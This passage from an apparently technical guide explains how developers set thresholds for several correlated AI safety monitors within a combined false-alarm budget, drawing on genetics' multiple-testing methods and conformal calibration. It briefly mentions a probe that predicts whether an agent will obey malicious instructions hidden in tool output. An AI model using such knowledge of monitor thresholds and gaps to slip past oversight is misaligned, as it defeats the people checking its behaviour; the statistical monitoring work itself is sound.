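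When joint rates differ, the best tree is the one with the highest total, because it gives the lowest limit. Kruskal's algorithm finds it by going through the pairs from the highest joint rate to the lowest, adding each link unless it would close a loop. Ramachandra and Natarajan give an example with four events, which can be treated as monitors 1 to 4, with rates of 35%, 19%, 13% and 20%. The highest joint rates are 3% for monitors 1 and 4, 2.2% for 1 and 3, and 1.9% for 3 and 4. The algorithm adds the first two links but skips the third, because monitors 3 and 4 are already connected through monitor 1. It then links monitors 2 and 4, whose joint rate is 1.8%. The single rates add up to 87% and the three chosen joint rates to 7%, so the limit is 80%. The highest combined rate possible with all these figures is 78.4%, which Ramachandra and Natarajan calculate with a method that becomes impractical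 for many monitors.

Kruskal's algorithm finds the best tree, as *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) states, although Yang and colleagues describe the tree it finds as possibly sub-optimal. The algorithm is also fast enough for any realistic number of monitors.

The formula works with any spanning tree, so the developer doesn't need to measure every pair. Suppose the developer adds an eleventh monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, tested it alongside only one of the ten, and found a joint rate of 0.08%. The new monitor can raise the combined rate by at most 0.02 percentage points, from 0.28% to 0.30%, however much it overlaps with the other nine.

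Sampling error can make the limit too low, because the algorithm favors pairs with high measured joint rates, and some of those will be high by chance. A developer can avoid this bias by choosing the tree on one half of the accounts and measuring the rates on the other half. All the rates also have to come from the same mix of traffic. If one team measured a pair on medical questions and another measured a second pair on computer code, combining their joint rates in one tree doesn't give a valid limit for the whole service.

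A developer that has all the monitors' verdicts on the same exchanges should calculate the combined rate by counting the exchanges that at least one monitor flagged. It doesn't need the pairwise figures for this, but they are useful for showing which monitors overlap.

### Overlap that comes from one type of traffic

Two monitors can be strongly correlated across a whole service even if they are independent within every part of it. Suppose that 1,600 of the million harmless exchanges come from a product for toxicologists, and that A and B each fire on half of them. If they fire independently there, both fire on 400. On the other 998,400 exchanges, A and B each fire on 200 and almost never fire together. Phi is zero within each part, but the two parts together give exactly the table for A and B at the start of this section, with a lift of 400 and a phi of 0.40.

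The combined rate is still 0.16%, but the monitors flag 75% of the toxicologists' exchanges and 0.04% of everyone else's. Setting separate thresholds for that product, or giving the monitors a description of its users, might help more than replacing a monitor.

To find out how much of the overlap comes from differences between types of traffic, the developer can calculate how many joint firings to expect if the monitors were independent within each type:

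expected joint firings = sum over types of (A's alerts × B's alerts / exchanges).

For the toxicology product, the expected overlap is 800 × 800 / 1,600 = 400. For the rest of the traffic, it is 200 × 200 / 998,400, or about 0.04. The total matches the 400 observed, so the type of traffic explains all of the overlap. If every type of traffic had the same alert rates, the expected overlap would be about 1, and the developer would have to look for another cause of the remaining 399.

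Kohli's shuffling test, which compared judges' errors on items of similar difficulty, works on the same principle. For monitors, the developer would shuffle each monitor's alerts among exchanges from the same product and in the same language, then count how often the monitors still fire together. Repeating the shuffle also shows how much that count varies by chance. In the toxicology example, shuffling would barely change the overlap.

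The types need to be fairly broad, and the developer should choose them before looking at the alerts. Very narrow types will appear to explain any overlap. If every exchange were its own type, the expected number of joint firings would always equal the observed number. Narrow types also contain few alerts, so their overlap statistics will be unreliable. Grouping exchanges by product, language and whether the model is acting as an agent is a sensible start.

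Results from Gorbett and colleagues suggest that such differences can be large. For one kind of probe, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 on simple factual statements and 0.19 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. These figures don't carry over to monitors, but they are a good reason not to assume that an overlap measured on one type of traffic applies to another.

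### Common triggers and latent factors

Developers can use a model of how the overlap arises to help predict the combined rate for a group of monitors they haven't run together. In a *common-trigger model*, some exchanges contain a feature that makes several monitors likely to fire, and the monitors are otherwise independent. In a *latent-factor model*, every exchange has a position on a hidden scale, such as how dangerous it sounds, and each monitor fires when its own noisy reading of that position is high enough. The tetrachoric correlation assumes a latent-factor model. Statisticians make the same distinction for medical and educational tests. As *CFA with binary variables in small samples* explains, a person either has HIV or doesn't, while a right answer in an exam usually means the person's ability is above a certain level.

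The simplest common-trigger model assumes that monitors fire only on exchanges with the trigger. If the trigger occurs at rate *t*, and the monitors have false-alarm rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

joint rate = *p*₁*p*₂ / *t*.

For A and B, this gives *t* = 0.1% × 0.1% / 0.04% = 0.25%, or 2,500 exchanges, with each monitor firing on 40% of them. But the table for A and B also fits a trigger that always sets off both monitors, and the toxicology product. With two monitors, the developer can't choose between these explanations from the counts alone. Adding a third monitor with the same single and pairwise rates makes a difference:

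| Explanation | Exchanges that set off all three | Flagged exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A trigger on 400 exchanges always sets off every monitor; other alarms never coincide | 400 | 2,200 |
| Each monitor fires on half of 1,600 toxicology exchanges; other alarms never coincide | 200 | 2,000 |
| Each monitor fires on 40% of 2,500 exchanges with a trigger, and nowhere else | 160 | 1,960 |

Even if a model fits every pair of monitors perfectly, a developer should therefore check it against the number of exchanges that set off three or more. The developer should also compare the model's predictions with logged scores at several thresholds. Conditional co-firing rises as the thresholds loosen under the bivariate normal model for A and B, but falls under a fixed trigger that always sets off both. Real traffic may contain several triggers as well as exchanges that generally sound dangerous,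 so one simple model may fit only part of the log.

These models should use exchanges that people have already judged harmless. Some statistical methods skip that step and estimate error rates from agreement alone. The best known, by Dawid and Skene, treats the true answer as a hidden category and assumes that the judges' errors are independent once that answer is known. Gorbett and colleagues tested an estimate of this kind as a ceiling on how often two models accept the same false claim, but on movie reviews the actual rate exceeded it in most cases. For monitors, a hidden category that makes all of them fire could be harmful requests or harmless questions about fatal doses, and the method could not distinguish the two unless someone read the exchanges.

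## Converting overlap into an effective number of tests

In the ten-monitor example, each monitor fires on 0.1% of harmless exchanges and the group flags 0.28%. About 2.8 independent monitors with the same individual rate would flag the same share, so the group's *effective number of tests* is 2.8. If the pattern of overlap stayed the same at looser thresholds, the developer could divide its 1% budget by 2.8 instead of 10.

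That figure comes from counting flagged exchanges in a log where all ten monitors ran. Geneticists have formulas that estimate the effective number of tests from pairwise correlations alone. For these ten monitors, the formulas give estimates from 3 to 10. A similar-looking formula for the *effective number of votes* gives 1.22. A developer who divided the false-alarm budget by 1.22 could get more than twice the false alarms it planned for.

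### Correlated tests in genetics

Studies of the genetic causes of disease test hundreds of thousands of markers, which are places where people's DNA differs. People tend to inherit neighboring markers together, so tests on neighbors often produce the same false positive. This makes a Bonferroni split over all the markers stricter than necessary. In 2001, Cheverud proposed estimating how many independent tests the correlated ones amount to, and correcting for that number instead.

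Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on...*, give the exact definition, which is the Šidák formula solved for the number of tests:

effective number of tests = ln(1 − combined rate) / ln(1 − individual rate).

For the ten monitors, the effective number of tests is ln(0.9972) / ln(0.999) = 2.80. When both rates are low, the result nearly equals the combined rate divided by the individual rate.

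The definition is only useful to someone who already knows the combined rate. Cheverud and later geneticists wanted a shortcut that needed only the correlations between markers, and most of their formulas use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix.

### Four formulas based on eigenvalues

A correlation matrix for ten monitors is a ten-by-ten table of the correlations between every pair. Each of its ten eigenvalues measures how much of the monitors' variation follows one pattern, and the eigenvalues always add up to ten. If the monitors are uncorrelated, there are ten separate patterns and every eigenvalue is 1. If they are identical, one pattern accounts for all the variation, so one eigenvalue is 10 and the rest are 0. *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies* (Bishop, 2023) gives an intermediate example, in which six measurements with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair have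 one eigenvalue of 4.0 and five of 0.4.

When all *K* monitors have the same pairwise correlation *r*, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (*K* − 1)*r* and each of the others is 1 − *r*. In the ten-monitor example, the phi coefficient between any two monitors is 0.8, so one eigenvalue is 8.2 and the other nine are 0.2. The large eigenvalue reflects all ten monitors firing together, and the small ones reflect differences between them.

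Cheverud's formula, which Nyholt rewrote in 2004, uses the variance of the eigenvalues, Var(*λ*):

1 + (*K* − 1)(1 − Var(*λ*)/*K*).

If the monitors are uncorrelated, the variance is 0 and the formula gives *K* effective tests; if they are identical, the variance is *K* and the formula gives 1. In the example, the variance is 6.4, so the formula gives 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24.

Li and Ji's formula (2005) adds up a contribution from each eigenvalue. An eigenvalue contributes its fractional part, plus 1 if it is at least 1. The eigenvalue of 8.2 contributes 1.2 and the nine eigenvalues of 0.2 contribute 0.2 each, for a total of 3.0. The result can jump when a correlation changes slightly. With ten equally correlated monitors, a phi of 0.77 gives 4 effective tests and a phi of 0.78 gives 3, although a difference that small could easily be sampling error.

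The formula that Galwey (2009), in *A new measure of the effective number of tests*, proposed changes smoothly instead:

(sum of √*λ*)² / (sum of *λ*).

For the ten monitors, this is (√8.2 + 9√0.2)² / 10 = 4.75.

Gao and colleagues (2008) sorted the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and counted how many they needed to reach 99.5% of the total. In the example, the largest eigenvalue accounts for 82% and each of the others adds 2%. Nine eigenvalues reach only 98%, so the effective number of tests is 10, the same as for independent monitors. A cutoff of 90% would give 5. As Halle and colleagues point out, the cutoff isn't tied to the error rate the user wants.

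### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes comes from survey sampling, where interviewers may question several members of one household. Ten relatives who tend to agree provide less information than ten strangers. If the correlation between any two answers is *r*, the average of *K* answers varies as much as the average of

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For the ten monitors, that is 10 / 8.2 = 1.22. The figures of about two or three votes for Kohli's and Scarinci's panels of model judges are of this kind.

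The formula is correct for its original purpose. In the ten-monitor example, the daily number of alerts has a variance of about 82,000, which is 8.2 times what it would be with independent monitors. But variance gives extra weight to exchanges that set off many monitors, while the combined false-alarm rate counts every flagged exchange once. An exchange with ten alerts adds 100 to the variance, compared with 1 for an exchange with a single alert. The 800 exchanges with the shared trigger therefore account for 98% of the variance but only 29% of the flagged exchanges.

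The table shows the result of dividing the developer's 1% budget by each number, assuming the pattern of overlap stays the same and the combined rate therefore remains 2.8 times the individual rate.

| Number used | Value | Rate allowed to each monitor | Combined false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective votes | 1.22 | 0.82% | 2.3% |
| Actual effective number of tests | 2.80 | 0.36% | 1.0% |
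| Li and Ji | 3.0 | 0.33% | 0.93% |
| Cheverud and Nyholt | 4.24 | 0.24% | 0.66% |
| Galwey | 4.75 | 0.21% | 0.59% |
| Gao, 99.5% cutoff | 10 | 0.10% | 0.28% |

Using the effective number of votes produces 2.3 times as many false alarms as the developer was willing to accept. The four genetic formulas stay within the budget here but leave some of it unused, though most still improve on an equal split. With the bell-shaped scores used earlier to calculate detection, a monitor at the Cheverud and Nyholt rate would catch 57% of harmful exchanges, compared with 46% under the equal split and 62% if the developer used the full budget.

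### What pairwise correlations can determine

The last section compared three patterns of ten monitors that have the same pairwise correlations. Their effective numbers of tests are 2.80, 1.25 and 1.22, but each of the formulas above would give the same result for all three.

The correlations do limit the possible values. When every monitor has the same low false-alarm rate and no phi is negative, the effective number of tests lies roughly between

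*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) and *K* − (*K* − 1)*r*,

where *r* is the average phi. The upper limit follows from the spanning-tree formula of Hunter and Worsley. For the ten monitors, it is 10 − 9 × 0.8 = 2.8.

The effective number of votes is the lower limit on the effective number of tests. Overlap lowers the combined rate most when the alerts are spread evenly over the flagged exchanges. The ten monitors raise 10,000 alerts, so they would flag about 1,220 exchanges if every flagged exchange drew 8.2 alerts. Dividing a false-alarm budget by the effective number of votes therefore keeps the combined rate within the budget only in this most favorable case.

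The upper limit is the more useful of the two for setting thresholds, because thresholds set with it stay within the budget as long as the average phi doesn't fall when they change. It is also never higher than Cheverud and Nyholt's estimate, because their formula works out to *K* − (*K* − 1) times the average squared phi, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. If the monitors have equal rates, a developer who has their phi coefficients therefore has no reason to prefer Cheverud and Nyholt's formula.

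All of these formulas work poorly when the monitors flag exchanges at different rates. For the earlier pair, in which monitor B fired only on exchanges that A also flagged, the correct number is 1, but Cheverud and Nyholt's formula gives 1.9, as if the two were nearly independent.

### Correlated alerts and correlated scores

Geneticists normally calculate the eigenvalues from correlations between the markers, which are close to the correlations between the test statistics. The equivalent for monitors is the correlation between their scores, which can differ greatly from phi. Using score correlations in the formulas can reverse the direction of the error.

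The table compares the formulas with the effective number for ten monitors that each have a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The last two columns assume the scores are jointly normal.

| | Shared trigger, phi 0.8 | Score correlation 0.5 | Score correlation 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual effective number of tests | 2.8 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| Cheverud and Nyholt | 4.24 | 7.75 | 2.71 |
| Li and Ji | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
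| Galwey | 4.75 | 7.59 | 3.44 |
| Gao, 99.5% cutoff | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Effective votes | 1.22 | 1.82 | 1.10 |

With phi, all four genetic formulas overestimate the effective number, so the thresholds are stricter than necessary. With score correlations, all but Gao's underestimate it, so the combined false-alarm rate exceeds the budget. At a score correlation of 0.5, dividing a 1% budget by Li and Ji's effective number of 6.0 would produce a combined rate of about 1.3%. A developer who takes an effective number from someone else's report needs to know which correlation the report used.

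### The number changes with the threshold

The formulas also give a single effective number for each correlation matrix, while the true number depends on how strict the tests are. *On multiple-testing correction in genome-wide association studies* (Escott-Price and Schmidt, 2008, also cited as Moskvina and Schmidt) reports that the overall error probability varies nonlinearly with the significance level of the individual tests. It found that existing corrections, which ignored this, often greatly overestimated the effective number. The paper's method also starts from pairwise correlations but accounts for the significance level. On a full genome scan, its estimate was only 8% above the result from permutation and took about 1% of the computing time.

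The theory also depends on the significance level. *Optimizing effective numbers of tests by vine copula modeling* (2020) states its main theorem for one fixed level.

For monitors with jointly normal scores, the effective number of tests rises as the thresholds get stricter. These figures are for ten monitors whose scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5.

| False-alarm rate of each monitor | Share of one monitor's false alarms that another given monitor also raises | Effective number of tests |
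| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 32% | 4.9 |
| 1% | 13% | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 5.4% | 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 2.3% | 9.2 |

An exchange that barely passes a lenient threshold on one monitor has a good chance of passing on another. An exchange with an extreme score on one monitor usually owes part of that score to something peculiar to the monitor, so the others score it less highly. If *b* is each monitor's false-alarm rate and *s* is the correlation between scores, the share of false alarms that two monitors have in common shrinks roughly in proportion to

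*b*^((1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*)).

At a correlation of 0.5, the exponent is 1/3, so cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold should multiply the shared fraction by about 0.46. The fraction in the table falls a little faster because the expression leaves out a factor that changes slowly with the threshold. At a correlation of 0.9, the exponent is only about 0.05, and the same cut would multiply the shared fraction by about 0.89.

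A shared trigger can have the opposite effect. Suppose the 800 trigger exchanges in the ten-monitor example always set off every monitor, and all other false alarms are independent. If the developer tightens the thresholds until only the trigger exchanges remain, all ten monitors fire on the same exchanges and the effective number of tests falls from 2.8 to 1. If the developer loosens them until each monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate, the trigger accounts for 800 of each monitor's 10,000 false alarms, and the effective number rises to about 9.3.

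This matters because developers usually calculate an effective number to loosen the thresholds. If the developer divides its 1% budget by 2.8, each monitor is allowed to fire on about 3,570 exchanges per million. If no further exchanges contain the trigger and the other alarms hardly ever coincide, the group will flag about 28,500 exchanges per million, or 2.85%. That is nearly three times the planned number of false alarms, even though the effective number was exactly right at the old thresholds.

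### How the formulas compare with permutation

Geneticists check these formulas with permutation tests. They randomly relabel people as patients or healthy controls, which removes any real link with the disease but keeps the correlations between markers. They then test every marker and record the most extreme result. After thousands of repetitions, they can set the threshold so that only 5% of the shuffled datasets produce a false positive.

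*Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) compared 10,000 such shuffles with an eigenvalue formula by Patterson, using data on about 359,000 markers in nearly 3,000 British people. The shuffles gave an effective number of 227,838 tests, while Patterson's formula gave 33,279, which would have made the threshold about seven times too lenient. Patterson designed the formula to detect ancestry groups in a population, and it works well for that. Dividing a false-alarm budget by the effective number of votes is a similar mistake.

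Dudbridge and Gusnanto considered the effective number of tests a useful heuristic. If a set of tests behaves like a certain number of independent ones, its most extreme results should follow a known distribution, and the most extreme results in their tests followed it closely. But they concluded that estimating the number directly from genetic data was still an open problem.

Halle and colleagues set the target error rate at 5% and calculated the actual rate under each formula, using numerical integration instead of shuffling. One of their simulations is close to the ten-monitor case, with 100 independent groups of ten tests and a correlation of 0.7 within each group. They also used 1,000 neighboring markers from chromosome 22 in a study of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

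| Formula | Estimate, 100 groups of ten | Actual error rate | Estimate, chromosome 22 | Actual error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheverud and Nyholt | 559 | 6.9% | 994 | 3.5% |
| Li and Ji | 400 | 9.3% | 424 | 7.8% |
| Galwey | 582 | 6.7% | 397 | 8.3% |
| Gao | 1,000 | 4.1% | 615 | 5.7% |

The correct effective number of tests was 702 for chromosome 22 and, judging by the error rates, about 800 for the simulation. Cheverud and Nyholt's formula and Gao's formula were each too low in one case and too high in the other. A formula that is conservative for one set of tests may therefore allow more false alarms than the budget permits for another.

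Applying a formula to each group of tests and adding the results can also give a different number from applying it to all the tests at once. In the simulation, Cheverud and Nyholt's formula gave 559 when Halle and colleagues added up the groups, but 996 when they used the full correlation matrix. Suppose five identical monitors look for malware, five other identical monitors look for questions about pathogens, and the two sets are uncorrelated. The effective number of tests is 2. Cheverud and Nyholt's formula correctly gives 1 for each set, but it gives 6 for all ten monitors together. The other three formulas give 2 either way.

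Other comparisons have been more favorable. *Avoiding the High Bonferroni Penalty in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) tested Gao's method on data from two kinds of genotyping chip and found that it came closest to the permutation threshold. *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)* also calls the method an excellent alternative to permutation. In *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies*, Li and Ji's formula agreed well with simulations. Gao's method probably does well on genomes because many markers nearly duplicate others, which produces eigenvalues close to zero. For ten equally correlated monitors, it would give an effective number below 10 only if phi were at least 0.95.

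Some of the good results concern averages or rankings, which are easier to get right than keeping to a budget. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* simulated tests on 30,910 genes. With Li and Ji's formula, the average error rate was on target at 5%, but the rate for some genes was well above that. A developer has one group of monitors, and an accurate average over thousands of other groups doesn't show that the error rate for that group is on target. Galwey found a correlation of 0.990 between the new formula's adjusted results and those from permutation over 2,000 genes. However, a formula that was too lenient by the same proportion for every gene could have an equally high correlation.

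The formulas differ enough to change a conclusion. In a worked example from the *Comparison of Methods*, the four formulas estimated that 23 markers in one gene amounted to 13, 15, 18 or 20 independent tests. The gene's link to depression was statistically significant with the two lower estimates but not with the two higher ones. When tested by simulation, the link was just short of significance.

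These failures occur because the eigenvalue formulas were not derived from the combined error rate, so there is no mathematical guarantee that they control it, as *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies* (2016) points out. The right correction also depends on the joint distribution of the test results, which one number can't fully describe. For this reason, Conneely and Boehnke (2007), in *So Many Correlated Tests, So Little Time!*, calculated the combined error rate directly from a multivariate normal distribution with the measured correlations. Their method matched permutation almost perfectly in a small fraction of the time.

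### When a formula is still useful

A developer that has run all its monitors on the same harmless traffic can count the flagged exchanges and set the thresholds directly on the combined rate (see the next section). It doesn't need to shuffle anything, because each harmless exchange serves the same purpose as one shuffled dataset. A formula is more useful when the developer has too little of this data or none.

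With little data, correlations between scores are much easier to estimate than the overlap between rare alerts. In a sample of 2,000 harmless exchanges, a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate raises about two false alarms, which is too few to measure any overlap. The same sample is enough to estimate a score correlation of 0.5 to within about 0.03, if the exchanges are independent and the scores roughly normal. The developer can then use Conneely and Boehnke's method to calculate the combined false-alarm rate at the thresholds it plans to use, whereas the eigenvalue formulas give the same effective number of tests at every threshold.

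That calculation is only as accurate as the normal distribution's fit in the tails. Han, Kang and Eskin (2009), in *Rapid and Accurate Multiple Testing Correction and Power Estimation*, found that genetic test results often departed from the normal distribution at very strict thresholds, even with thousands of people. Monitors' scores have less reason to be normally distributed, and a small sample may contain no trigger that sets off every monitor.

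A formula can also help when there are many monitors and no log covers all of them. Suppose different teams run 60 monitors with equal false-alarm rates and have measured every pair at some point on comparable traffic. If phi averages 0.3, the upper limit is 60 − 59 × 0.3 = 42.3. Each monitor's share of the budget could then be about 42% larger than under a Bonferroni split, provided phi stays as high at the looser thresholds. A correlation matrix put together from separate comparisons may have negative eigenvalues, which a matrix from a single complete dataset never has. Galwey's formula sets them to zero, but this assumes they are small.

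Bishop recommends the Cheverud and Nyholt formula for readers of published clinical trials, who may know roughly how closely the outcomes are correlated but can't reanalyze the patients' data. An outside reviewer of a company's monitors may be in the same position, and the formula can give them a rough idea of whether ten monitors behave more like three independent ones or nine. The R package described in CRAN's *Package {poolr}* includes all four genetic formulas.

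In *Extending effective multiplicity for independent designs in multichannel fNIRS studies*, Yamamoto, Kawai and colleagues (2026) applied Galwey's formula to brain imaging with 44 channels, and the effective number of tests leveled off at around 25. They recommend it only when there are more participants than channels, because the estimate can otherwise be too low. A monitor log will almost always have more exchanges than monitors, but if it contains only a handful of alerts, the phi coefficients are too unreliable to use in any of these formulas.

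## Setting thresholds on the combined false-alarm rate

A developer that has every monitor's scores on the same harmless exchanges can choose a combined false-alarm rate and look up the thresholds that produce it. For example, if the ten monitors have scored a reference set of 40,000 harmless exchanges and the budget is 1%, the monitors may together flag 400 exchanges.

1. For each monitor, convert every score to a tail rank, the share of the reference set that scores at least as high. The highest score has a tail rank of 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025%.
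2. For each exchange, keep the smallest of its ten tail ranks.
3. Sort the exchanges by that smallest rank, and find the largest cutoff that at most 400 exchanges fall at or below.
4. Set each monitor's threshold at the lowest score whose tail rank is within the cutoff.
5. Apply the thresholds to other harmless exchanges, from accounts that are not in the reference set, and count how many the monitors flag.

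Tail ranks put the monitors on a common scale, which is necessary because a probe's score of 0.9 can't be compared directly with a prompted model's 7 out of 10. If an exchange has a tail rank of 0.2% on one monitor and more than 3% on the other nine, the group uses the smallest rank and flags the exchange at any cutoff of 0.2% or more.

Under an equal split, each of the ten monitors fires on its 40 highest-scoring exchanges, and together they flag 112 different exchanges. If the monitors overlap in the same pattern at looser thresholds, step 3 gives a cutoff of about 0.36%, at which each monitor fires on about 143 exchanges and the group flags 400. A developer can also give the monitors unequal shares of the budget instead of a common cutoff.

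The budget has to count exchanges. If it is set per agent session instead, the developer should take each monitor's highest score in the session and rank it among harmless sessions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026; not the geneticist behind the eigenvalue formula) explains why. If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt and an agent makes ten attempts at a task, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and it is 40% if the attempts are independent. The same limits apply to ten monitors reading one exchange.

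Prompted monitors often give whole-number scores, which limits the false-alarm rates they can run at. If a monitor gives a 10 to 0.2% of harmless exchanges and a 9 to another 0.3%, it can run at 0.2% or 0.5% but not at 0.36%, so the procedure would set it to fire only on a 10. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of early warnings for failing agents, found that coarse scores can prevent a monitor from raising any alerts. With thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate, 25 of its 48 test runs produced no alerts, because too many successful sessions had reached the highest risk level. An earlier version of the software also counted scores exactly at the threshold as alerts, which raised the false-alarm rate in several runs. Averaging several samples from a prompted monitor, as Pramod and colleagues do, gives finer scores and fewer ties.

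### The minimum-p method

The procedure adapts Westfall and Young's method for multiple testing. A tail rank is a p-value, the probability that a harmless exchange would score at least as high as the observed score. Their method sets the cutoff so that the smallest p-value in a group of tests falls below it only as often as the error budget allows.

*A Reporting Guideline for Observational Studies in Metabolomic Epidemiology* gives template wording for the permutation version, in which the cutoff for a 5% error rate is the 500th lowest of 10,000 p-values, each the smallest from one shuffled dataset. Similarly, the cutoff in the monitor example is the 400th lowest of 40,000 smallest tail ranks.

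Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, compared this cutoff with the best cutoff available to someone who knew the true dependence between tests. The two cutoffs converge as the number of tests grows, provided that the tests form many small independent blocks and few of them have a real effect to detect. Ten monitors don't meet those conditions, but the developer doesn't rely on this result because it samples harmless exchanges directly. Its cutoff therefore approaches the best common cutoff as the reference set grows.

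Peluso, Glen and Ebbels (2021), in *Multiple-testing correction in metabolome-wide association studies*, define the effective number of tests at a given budget as the budget divided by the cutoff. For the ten monitors, this is 1% / 0.36%, or about 2.8. Here the effective number results from the calibration and is useful mainly for reporting. Peluso and colleagues also give a range for the cutoff, based on how far its position in the sorted list could vary by chance. With 40,000 independent exchanges and a 1% budget, the 95% range runs from about the 361st to the 439th lowest value.

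The effective number should never exceed the number of monitors. If the tail ranks come from the same reference set, the cutoff can't be lower than the Bonferroni share, because ten monitors at 0.1% flag at most 1% of the set. But some studies of blood chemistry have found effective numbers more than four times the actual number of tests. Peluso and colleagues trace such results to data that don't fit the statistical test, and warn that one test with erroneously small p-values is enough to bias the cutoff. For monitors, the likely cause is a monitor whose tail ranks come from older traffic or an earlier version. If the cutoff for ten monitors and a 1% budget is clearly below 0.1%, the developer should look for that monitor before tightening all ten.

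### Why the cutoff has to come from the data

The 0.36% figure assumes that the pattern of overlap stays the same as the thresholds loosen. The table shows the cutoff the procedure would find under other assumptions. The last column uses the same bell-shaped score distribution as the earlier detection figures.

| How the ten monitors' false alarms behave as thresholds loosen | Cutoff for a 1% budget | Effective number of tests | Harmful exchanges each monitor catches |
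| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never coincide | 0.10% | 10 | 46% |
| Normally distributed scores, correlation 0.5 | 0.12% | 8.2 | 49% |
| Shared trigger stays at 800 per million; other alarms never coincide | 0.17% | 5.8 | 53% |
| Shared alarms grow in proportion | 0.36% | 2.8 | 62% |
| Identical monitors | 1% | 1 | 75% |

The third and fourth rows are indistinguishable at the original thresholds because the ten monitors together flag 2,800 exchanges per million in both. In the third row, the 800 trigger exchanges use 0.08 percentage points of the budget, and the ten monitors divide the remaining 0.92 points between them. Each monitor can therefore flag 0.08% + 0.092%, or about 0.17%, of traffic. Setting each to 0.36% would produce the nearly threefold overrun described earlier.

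The developer can use logged scores to measure how overlap changes with the threshold, but not how looser thresholds change the traffic. When the monitors block more replies, more users rephrase and try again, and any monitor that receives another's warnings receives more of them. The developer can test for these effects by first applying the new thresholds to a random 5% of accounts. On a service with a million exchanges a day, that is 50,000 exchanges a day, about 500 of them flagged. One day of data is then enough for a fairly precise estimate, unless a few accounts dominate the sample.

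### How much harmless traffic is enough

The precision of a measured false-alarm rate depends on how many exchanges the monitors flag. As with joint firings, 400 independent flagged exchanges give a standard error of 5% of the measured rate, so a measured rate of 1% means a true rate between roughly 0.9% and 1.1%.

| Combined false-alarm rate | Harmless exchanges for a 5% standard error | For a 10% standard error | Minimum for any 95% guarantee |
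| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 400,000 | 100,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 29,956 |

Clustering raises these figures. If flagged exchanges come in groups of ten from the same customer, the developer needs about 400 groups, or 4,000 flagged exchanges. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that requires 400,000 harmless exchanges.

The last column applies Gao's formula for whether a threshold can be set. With the smallest usable set, the monitors fire only on scores higher than every score in the set. If the true rate at that threshold were 1%, the chance that none of 299 independent exchanges exceeded it would be 0.99^299, just under 5%. With fewer exchanges, a rate above 1% can't be ruled out even if none of them exceeds the threshold. For a 10% budget, the minimum is 29. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent harmless task templates, so the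 method set no threshold. A monitor without a threshold raises no false alarms because it never fires, and Gao rightly doesn't count that as success.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), a study of warning signs that a language model is deteriorating, includes a synthetic check of what happens when a developer ignores such minimums. It set thresholds for twelve independent signals so that none raised a false alarm on two calibration series. On new healthy series, the individual false-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 58%, and the combined rate was 98.5%.

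The held-out check in step 5 has its own sampling error, in addition to the error in the cutoff. With 40,000 exchanges in each set, the held-out count should usually fall between about 345 and 455. A count of 480 would be a reason to look for differences between the two sets. The developer should use the held-out set only once. If the developer keeps adjusting the cutoff until the check passes, the held-out set becomes part of the calibration data, and another check requires fresh data.

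A large gap between the target and measured false-alarm rates can be a sign that the reference traffic was unrepresentative. Gao tested a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The threshold came from 100 harmless cases and allowed a 10% false-alarm rate, with a margin for chance, but the probe raised alarms on 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7%. If both sets came from the same distribution, a rate that high would occur less than 0.2% of the time. A larger calibration set of the same kind would probably have given a more precise estimate of the same wrong threshold.

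### Upper confidence bounds and conformal calibration

A cutoff that flags exactly 1% of the reference set will flag more than 1% of new traffic about half the time. The developer can leave a margin for this in two standard ways.

A developer using an upper confidence bound chooses the loosest cutoff for which it can be, say, 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is within the budget. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the general method and recommends the exact binomial bound whenever the outcome is yes or no, as it is here, since the monitors either flag a harmless exchange or don't.

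Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, needs a much smaller margin. For a reference set of *n* exchanges, the developer chooses the loosest cutoff that satisfies

(flagged exchanges + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ budget.

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next, unseen exchange as flagged by the monitors. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over many possible reference sets.

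| Harmless exchanges in the set | Flagged at exactly 1% | Allowed by conformal risk control | Allowed by a 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | about 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 39 | 29 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 399 | about 367 |

With 1,000 exchanges, a developer using the conformal rule has a 46% chance of exceeding its 1% budget, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. The upper bound prevents most such overruns but leaves 60% of the budget unused, compared with only 8% with 40,000 exchanges. A developer with plenty of logged traffic can therefore use the upper bound without losing much of its budget. It should prefer this stronger guarantee because it will deploy one set of thresholds rather than an average of many.

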